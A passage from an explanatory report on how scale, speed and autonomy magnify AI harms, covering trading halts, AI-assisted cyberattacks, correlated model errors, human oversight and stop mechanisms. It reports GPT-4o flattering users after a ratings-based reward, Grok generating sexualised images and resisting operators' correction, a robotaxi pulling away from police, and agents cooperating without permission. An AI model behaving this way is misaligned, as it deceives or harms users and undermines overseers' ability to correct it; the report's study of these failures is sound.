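| Braun and colleagues | 478 companies, 2007–2008 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 shares, 2014 | 526 | 5.3 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 shares, 2021 | 1,461 | 14.6 |

The last column follows from the other two, and the comparison is rough because the samples differ. The rise in 2021 is also partly due to one unusual day, 28 January, when small investors were driving up the prices of several shares that professionals had bet against. American Airlines alone had 444 jumps that day. Without them, the rate is about 10 per share. Programs handled 92% of US share volume by 2019, but it is unclear whether jumps became much more common as machines took over trading.

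Large orders and thin liquidity now seem to explain the price jumps better than crowds of programs do, although the two later studies come from the same university group and are not fully independent. Whatever causes a jump, nobody can respond within 1.5 seconds. The jumps end by themselves, and most are small. In 2007 and 2008, about a quarter had almost completely reversed after a single trade, while about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the way after 100 trades.

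### How trading halts work

With a trading halt, people at an exchange decide in advance how large a price move is too large, and the exchange's computers detect such a move and pause trading. During the five-second pause of May 2010, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). That was too little time for a person to investigate anything, but enough for buyers to place new orders before the next sale pushed the price down again.

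The pause seems to have worked. It began just as the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, and the price recovered even though the mutual fund's program, the original seller, kept selling until about 2:51. So the pause probably helped by interrupting the rapid trading among the other programs. But this is one event, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators agreed that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough if important news broke. A pause is most useful when the fall is a mistake. If the shares are worth less, traders need time to work out the new price, and a pause can only postpone the fall.

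The pause also covered only the futures, and the worst prices in individual shares came afterwards. Later that May, the SEC's chair told Congress that the regulator was working with the exchanges on limits that would pause trading in a single share after a large price move. The first version paused trading for five minutes if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. This would have caught the one-cent trades but not the typical jump that Johnson and colleagues counted. A limit tight enough to catch such jumps would interrupt trading many times a day, usually when the price was about to correct itself.

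Trading halts suit markets because a short pause does most traders little harm and the exchange can cancel the worst trades afterwards. But a company under cyberattack can't cancel the theft of its customers' data, and taking its systems offline may stop its business altogether.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The victim of a cyberattack usually can't switch off the attacker's system, so carrying out a response means cutting off the attacker's access, for example by disconnecting machines, changing passwords or closing the flaw that let the attacker in.

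Reports of successful attacks rose steeply in Japan in October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), businesses notified the country's privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. That is about 52 a day, up from 10 in September and 3 in that fiscal year. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number is higher.

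It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but Xinhua's account of the regulator's figures does not attribute any to AI. The PHP flaws are an unlikely explanation, since the first known attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, a day after the count ended. We also can't tell from the number of reports how fast each attack was. The time spent deciding how to stop an attack does seem to have mattered, though. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* cites experts who warn that slow decision-making in Japanese organisations is allowing the damage to spread.

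Detection can evidently be slow for a whole country too. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts could see a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a corresponding rise in their use.

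The attackers use software that lets an AI agent plan and carry out a break-in with ordinary hacking tools. Security teams originally developed such software to test their own defences. The most prominent example is Artex. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses under attack are new, and that the AI agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts, and cost little to run. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen.

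### Hutchins against "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins is a security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files for ransom. He thinks companies selling AI security products have misled people about speed. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) disputes the claims that AI has brought attacks up to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

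Hutchins points out that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. By January 2021 the malicious program Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems. Its later versions searched victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and replied in the victims' names. Language models are also slow compared with ordinary code. He estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

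His most extreme example is SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. The table shows what this rate implies if the worm starts on one machine and never slows down.

| Time before anyone stops it | Doublings | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 12 |
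| 1 minute | 7 | 130 |
| 2 minutes | 14 | 18,000 |
| 5 minutes | 35 | 42 billion |
| 10 minutes | 71 | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

The last two rows are impossible because there were never that many computers. If 100,000 machines had the flaw, the worm would reach them all in 17 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. In practice it took longer, because infected machines wasted more and more attempts on machines that already had the worm, and the traffic clogged the network.

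A security team that cut its response time from ten minutes to five would still have been too slow to stop Slammer, but a company that had already installed the fix Microsoft released six months earlier didn't need to respond at all. This is why Hutchins prefers preventive defence to a race between AI systems. Prevention reduces the number of targets and works equally well however fast the attacker is.

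The NCSC's findings support him on this point, but another part of his case now looks weaker. On 3 September, he argued that most criminals had not taken up generative AI, "at least not yet". By the NCSC's account, AI-assisted attacks began to rise that same month. Prevention also requires someone to know about the flaw, since nobody could have installed a fix for the PHP flaws before the developers wrote one.

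### What AI adds

A worm is fast because it does one thing. The Slammer worm, for example, could enter a machine only through one flaw in one product. Breaking into a particular company took a skilled person hours or days of looking around, trying something, working out why it had failed and thinking of something else. An AI agent is slower than a worm, but it can do much of this work in minutes.

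This matters because defenders are used to intruders who work at a human pace. Suppose an intruder needs six hours to find a company's customer database, and the company's security team needs four hours to notice and remove an intruder. The team usually removes the intruder in time. If an AI agent finds the database in 30 minutes, the same team is three and a half hours too late. The agent is only 12 times as fast as the person, a small speedup compared with Slammer's, but it finishes before the team can stop it.

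AI also shortens the time before an attack. According to the NCSC, a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In the WordPress case from the previous section, an AI model did in hours what might have taken a person months. Installing security fixes once a month was often enough when attackers needed two months to use a flaw.

AI may also help defenders respond faster, which AI Impacts lists as a counterargument to its own case. So far it seems to help attackers more. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Part of the reason may be that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another one, but a hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects its patient records causes the kind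 of disruption the attacker wanted. Knight's staff made things worse with a hasty repair, and an automated defender could make the same kind of mistake much faster.

For now, the attacking agents make so many attempts that they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. A company that monitors its network can still get an early warning, but the warning helps only if someone reads it, and Knight's staff did not act on the 97 they received.

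## Running many copies and reaching many people

A company can run more copies of an AI system just by adding computing power, without the search and hiring that a second good accountant would require. Each copy has the same skills and faults as the first. This adds to the potential for harm in three ways: small harms add up when many copies cause them (volume), a single flaw affects everyone who uses the system (reach), and many copies can fail at the same moment (common-cause failure).

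Volume and reach raise the average amount of harm. Failures that share a cause can make the worst day far worse without changing the average, so they need separate treatment.

### Millions of images in days

Photo-editing software has long let people fake nude pictures of others, but it took patience. From 29 December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could alter photos of real people by typing a sentence to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to undress women or children, and Grok posted the results publicly from its X account.

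Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, an average of more than two a second.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images, classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised with the help of AI, and scaled up the result. Its total includes images of men and children, which explains part of the difference.

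The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, and Vergnolle (2026) overstates its certainty by writing "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Some of the adult images may therefore have harmed nobody, but neither this nor the sampling error changes the order of magnitude.

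xAI had central control of Grok and eventually used it. As Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports, the company restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, 11 and 16 days after the launch. These measures could prevent new images but did nothing about the old ones. By Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

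The authorities took much longer to act. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was still working on the case in October, according to its *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). An EU ban on tools for undressing people in photos took effect only in December. Vergnolle argues that existing EU law should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement.

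### An update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and supported impulsive decisions. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to favor answers that agree with them.

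According to OpenAI, the release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The stop time was therefore about five days, with more of it spent on detection than on repair.

No one has counted the people the update harmed, and most users probably suffered nothing worse than empty praise. But with so many users, even rare effects matter. If one user in 100,000 had made a serious mistake on the model's encouragement, that would be 5,000 people, far more than one human adviser with the same fault could have misled.

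### How a shared flaw changes the worst day

Suppose 1,000 businesses each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one of them has a failure each day. The table compares what happens if the failures are independent with what happens if they all come from a shared flaw.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
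| Chance of ten or more failures on the same day | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on a bad day | a handful | 1,000 |

If the 1,000 businesses fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years, but if they share a flaw, all of them fail together about once every three years. Until then, the shared system looks better because nearly every day passes without a failure. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that the businesses don't share a flaw.

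Insurance works because losses are mostly independent. If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer covering all 1,000 businesses pays out an average of $1 million a day, whether the failures are independent or come from a shared flaw. A reserve of $10 million is enough on practically every day if the failures are independent, but with a shared flaw the insurer may receive no claims for years and then owe $1 billion at once.

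Backups rely on independence too. If a main system and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on one day in a million. If both run the same faulty model, the backup adds no protection. Even if just 1% of each system's failures come from a shared cause, they fail together about 11 times as often as they would if all their failures were unrelated.

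A second opinion is useful because it can catch mistakes in the first. A patient who sees two doctors gains little if both rely on the same diagnostic program, and may be worse off, since agreement makes people more confident even when the diagnosis is wrong. Using a different program would help only if it makes different mistakes.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, for example in hiring or lending. They compare this to planting a single variety of crop, which one disease can wipe out. They prove that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even when no unexpected shock causes the shared algorithm to fail.

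In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms go in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can produce its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm does its own ranking instead, it gets the highest-ranked remaining applicant from a fresh assessment, which may have caught something the algorithm missed.

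Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that can use the same algorithm to hire. They show that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it. The result does not hold for a nearly perfect algorithm, which would be worth sharing because a fresh assessment could add almost nothing.

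In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at the effect on applicants. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that doesn't help if every employer rejects them for the same reason. The researchers measured this by dividing the share of people whom all systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants, and their decisions are independent, all three will reject 12.5% of applicants. If all three actually reject 25%, the ratio is 2.

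They tested whether systems built from the same parts would have higher ratios. Systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios on three standard datasets. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Light adaptation led to more shared failures than thorough retraining did. Sharing a supplier therefore creates a risk of common failure, but the size of that risk depends on how each customer adapts the model.

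### Different models, same mistakes

Copies of one language model make very similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. On one set of questions, the errors in repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Errors from different models were also related, with a correlation of 0.59.

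*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the errors different models make. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be the same across models.

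Agreement between models is correspondingly weak evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

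**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation. For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same sort could never raise the result above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 sentence pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

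Comparing models two at a time may understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the similarity between pairs of models implied only about 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the excess might also come from wrong official answers, which Chandra and colleagues found among their physics problems.

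Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is expected, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3. He found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting website Metaculus, though his test was too small to rule this out and those people were unusually skilled.

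Some pairs of models are less alike than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 for eight other models. Yet in Kohli's test, a version of Claude and a version of Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60. The results don't contradict each other, because the versions and tasks differed. But they suggest that a business can't assume two models will fail independently at its own task just because they did at another.

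### Are the questions just hard?

Models might make mistakes together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two students take a test without copying from each other. Both always get the easy half right, and each gets 40% of the hard half wrong. Each student is wrong on 20% of the test, so if their mistakes were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. But they are both wrong on about 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of the test.

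Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. It is more credible coming from them because Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture and Garg worked on the leaderboard study. When they reanalysed the same two leaderboards and accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the larger leaderboard, some similarity remained and seemed to depend on who had made the models.

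The correction can also remove too much. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question just looks hard. OpenAI's models appeared independent when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but adding models from other companies revealed what they had in common. Kohli used disagreement among people as a separate measure of difficulty, and it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. However, the questions that divide people are not necessarily the ones that are hard for a machine.

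The dispute over why models fail together matters less for estimating harm than for choosing a remedy. A business whose main system and backup both fail has no working system, whether the cause was a shared blind spot or a hard problem. A different model may help with a blind spot, but a problem that is hard for every model may need more information or a person, or may have no good answer.

### Fleets of AI agents in finance

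A bank can survive some bad loans because most borrowers don't default on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, ask what happens if many financial firms use AI agents built on the same foundation model. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Its theoretical model uses illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from real agents.

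Their main result is that when agents share a model, system-wide losses have a minimum that adding more agents can't lower. In the earlier example, with 1,000 independent deployments, five or six fail on the worst day in 1,000, or roughly 0.5%. With a million, about 1,100 fail, or 0.11%, so the share that fails on a bad day shrinks as the number of deployments grows. If they all share one flaw, 100% fail on such a day, however many there are.

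Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents affect each other. If one agent's failure brings down enough others, the failures keep spreading instead of dying out. Agents that defer to each other under stress can also fail together even if they share no flaw. In the crash of 2010, high-frequency trading programs amplified each other's selling in a similar way. A fleet that uses one model is also more attractive to attackers, who can gain much more from a single attack.

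They conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. This conclusion depends partly on assuming that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent takes it, which is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second but much less so for one that a bank holds overnight.

Some early evidence suggests that financial agents might trade in the same direction. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes language models that agreed on trading signals although each received its questions separately and none could see the others' answers. If such models controlled a lot of money, they could buy or sell together without any communication for a regulator to detect.

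Monoculture doesn't always make people worse off overall, but an acceptable average can hide people who are rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in its model of a hiring market, shared advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare. Kim and colleagues found effects in both directions when they simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even though the firms used a mix of models, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But when firms had one job each and applicants could choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

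### Fixing and checking every copy at once

Identical copies are also easier to repair. If 1,000 clerks have learned a procedure wrongly, someone has to retrain them all, and a few will forget. If one company runs 1,000 copies of a model with the same fault, it can replace them all within about a day, as OpenAI did. But a mistake in the repair also reaches everyone, as does an attacker who gains control of the update system.

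Copies of one model are also easier to audit than a workforce of people or a mix of different programs, because an auditor who tests one copy on 10,000 refunds learns something about every copy. This advantage is weaker when customers give their copies different instructions, tools and data, and an audit goes out of date when the supplier changes the system. Any check of Grok's behaviour before 29 December, for example, would have been out of date the day the new feature appeared.

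### Staged release and mixed models

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems, and then extends it to 10% and finally to everyone. A flaw found in the first stage has reached a hundredth as many people as it would have in a full release. The main drawback is delay. When the update fixes a security flaw, 99% of users have to wait for it, and attackers may work out the flaw by studying the fix. For the PHP flaws described earlier, releasing the fixes slowly could have been worse than not releasing them at all.

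Staged release also misses rare problems. If a system has 500 million users, a first stage of 1% reaches 5 million people. A flaw that seriously harms one user in 10 million has about a 60% chance of harming nobody in that group, but would harm about 50 people after a full release. A flaw that appears only on a certain date could go undetected at every stage.

People also have to look for the right thing. Before releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A larger trial judged by the same ratings would probably have been just as favourable, because the ratings were part of the problem.

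Using several models limits how much can fail at once. If the 1,000 businesses in the example split equally among five models with unrelated flaws, a failure affects 200 of them instead of 1,000. Failures happen about five times as often, so the average number of businesses affected over time stays the same. The drawbacks are that someone has to test and maintain five systems, some businesses get a model that isn't the best, and attackers have five sets of flaws to search.

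Real models' flaws are not unrelated, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models in which one might check the other, and asked how often both would accept the same false claim. For two models that each accept a share *p* of false claims, with a correlation *r* between their errors, the answer is:

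**both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

If each model has a probability *p* of 20% of accepting a false claim, two independent models both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Making each model more accurate helps more. If *p* falls to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

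Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 models by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the activity another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Coming from a different family is therefore a poor guide to whether one model is a useful check on another.

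Choosing models by how they behave seems to work somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer open-ended questions and measured how well a computer could compress two models' answers together. If one answer helps to compress the other, the two models write in similar ways. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou studied the problem partly because of a 2026 attack in which hundreds of AI agents cooperated without permission.

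Putting every question to several models costs several times as much and can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat using the best one. A second model may still be worth its cost if, unlike in a majority vote, disagreement prompts someone to look again.

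### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these central repairs depend on the supplier running the copies. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a company providing access through its own service can keep moderating how people use a model, while releasing the weights irreversibly gives up that control.

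If Grok's image editor had been available in this form, xAI's restrictions in January would have applied only to the copies on its own computers. The company could have published a safer version, but those using the tool to undress people in photos would have had the least reason to install it. In the formula for harm, the stop time for such copies has no fixed limit, because nobody can stop them all.

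Downloadable weights also protect users from some failures. A company running its own copy of a model doesn't receive a bad update unless it installs one, and outside researchers can examine the model without the supplier's permission. But downloaded copies of one model share its original flaws, so the businesses using them can still fail together, and each has to find and fix the problem separately.

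Keeping the weights private preserves central control only for a time. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to a certain standard cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more developers can train their own models with the same abilities, and the original supplier can't repair or withdraw those models.

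## Acting without a person approving each step

An AI agent that handles payments can prepare each one for a person to approve, make payments while a person watches and can step in, or make them with nobody watching. The agent is equally skilled in every case, but more of its mistakes reach the bank when nobody approves the payments first, and the mistakes continue for longer when nobody is watching. A system's autonomy therefore depends largely on the people who deploy it.

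### Approving, watching or neither

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses parking to illustrate levels of human control. In an ordinary car, the driver checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver chooses the space and starts the manoeuvre, but can pause it if small children come past. A driverless car finds a space by itself after its owner walks away.

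Some systems fall between full autonomy and human approval of each step. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, mentions systems that act alone on well-defined subtasks and systems that hand control back when they encounter something unexpected.

An approver sees an error before it takes effect, which lowers *p*, the share of actions that do harm. A watcher usually sees it afterwards, so *p* stays the same but the stop time falls. Without either, the error continues until a customer complains or the accounts don't add up.

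In the refund example from the first section, 1,000 agents make six wrong refunds an hour, at $500 each. Suppose an approver would catch nine errors in ten, and the retailer fixes the fault after two hours if anyone is approving or watching. If no one is, the retailer discovers the fault in its monthly accounts.

| Arrangement | Wrong refunds paid per hour | Time until the stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
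| A person approves each refund | 0.6 | 2 hours | $600 |
| A person watches and can intervene | 6 | 2 hours | $6,000 |
| Nobody watches | 6 | 720 hours | $2.16 million |

The difference between approving an AI's actions and watching them matters most when nobody can undo the action. Perez suggests that the law should require a delay for some of these actions, so that a transfer settles later or a deleted file stays recoverable for a time. A watcher could then prevent harm almost as well as an approver could, without reviewing every action. This doesn't work where delay is dangerous, as it might be in a hospital.

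### Why companies cut back on review

Having a person approve every step can cost more than the losses it prevents. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a refund, the retailer would need 500 people to keep up with its 1,000 agents. At $20 an hour, they would cost $10,000 an hour and prevent about $2,700 in losses. The retailer would do better to let most refunds through and have a few people check the largest ones. If each error cost $5,000 instead of $500, the same 500 people would prevent $27,000 in losses an hour and would be worth paying for.

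Competition adds to the pressure to reduce human review. In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on costly human checks or lose to rivals that do. AI systems could then gain influence without plotting for it, because people would give it to them. This was a prediction, and the paper does not measure how much review organisations have given up.

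The prediction is most plausible for small errors that someone can correct later. A company has a good reason to keep checking when it pays for its own large errors, whatever its rivals do, but much less reason when the damage falls on other people. The retailer loses $500 on each wrong refund, but it might lose nothing if its agents sent abusive messages to strangers.

Even without competition, people use automation partly to save attention. Herrmann notes that designers of AI systems aim to reduce the user's work, and that someone with many automated processes at home has no time to supervise each one continuously. He therefore recommends that users intervene occasionally, with controls that make this quick and let the system resume afterwards.

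### Reviewers who trust too much or too little

A reviewer who checks 120 refunds an hour would see a wrong one about once every 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. If bored reviewers caught only one error in ten instead of nine in ten, the two-hour loss would rise from $600 to $5,400, and the retailer would still be paying for 500 reviewers.

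Herrmann calls this problem over-trust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability justifies. Under-trust is also a problem, because people waste effort checking and correcting good work. He gives the example of systems that predict when industrial equipment will fail. These often raise false alarms when new, and a plant that acted on every warning would replace many working pumps. His chapter is conceptual and does not measure how many errors real reviewers miss. The nine-in-ten figure in the refund example is also hypothetical, and a company that relies on human approval would need to measure its own, perhaps by adding known errors to the work under review.

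Someone monitoring an AI agent also has to intervene when something goes wrong. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The bystanders' inaction was unusual. Research that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten public conflicts. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, whereas someone watching an AI agent may not recognise the danger, may lack the authority to stop the agent, and may worry that stopping it halfway will do damage.

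### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also studied incidents in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each one, the models recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have.

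In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. Withdrawing a product afterwards does not count as stopping it, so a fatal crash that is over in a second counts as unstopped even if the manufacturer recalls every car the next day.

People and institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and infrastructure providers such as cloud companies cut off the system in another 34 cases. Only 32, or 13%, were technical stops built into the system, what people usually call a kill switch.

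The next table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. Assistive systems support a human decision. The third column follows from his other counts.

| Type of system | Stopped | Not stopped, though a stop was available | No stop available, mainly for lack of legal authority | No stop available, mainly for lack of technology |
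|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic (883) | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive (210) | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic (120) | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems were stopped more often than non-agentic ones, even after Perez accounted for the type of harm. He can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. It may also be because an agent usually has an operator who can withdraw it, whereas a fake video can circulate long after its maker has switched off the program.

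In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no available stop, the missing element was technical, compared with 71 of 538 cases for non-agentic systems. This supports the idea that autonomy lengthens the stop time, because often nobody has built the means to intervene. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about the agents companies now use for office work.

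The table also shows that in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that went unstopped, a stop was available but nobody used it, compared with 30 in which the technology was missing. A better off switch would not have helped in those 47 cases unless someone had also noticed the problem and decided to act, which was Knight Capital's difficulty in 2012.

For non-agentic systems, the usual gap was a lack of clear legal authority to order a stop. Perez also found that only seven of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies contain a binding requirement about stopping. He counts only two systems that worked against attempts to stop or correct them: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

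### Weak agreement and missing incidents

The two models often disagreed. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but these scores are still low.

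The 80% figure is more reliable than the scores suggest. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and where no other rule applied, he assumed a stop had occurred. The opposite assumption would raise the share of unstopped incidents to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 82.6%. Their agreement doesn't prove the coding correct, because two models can make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

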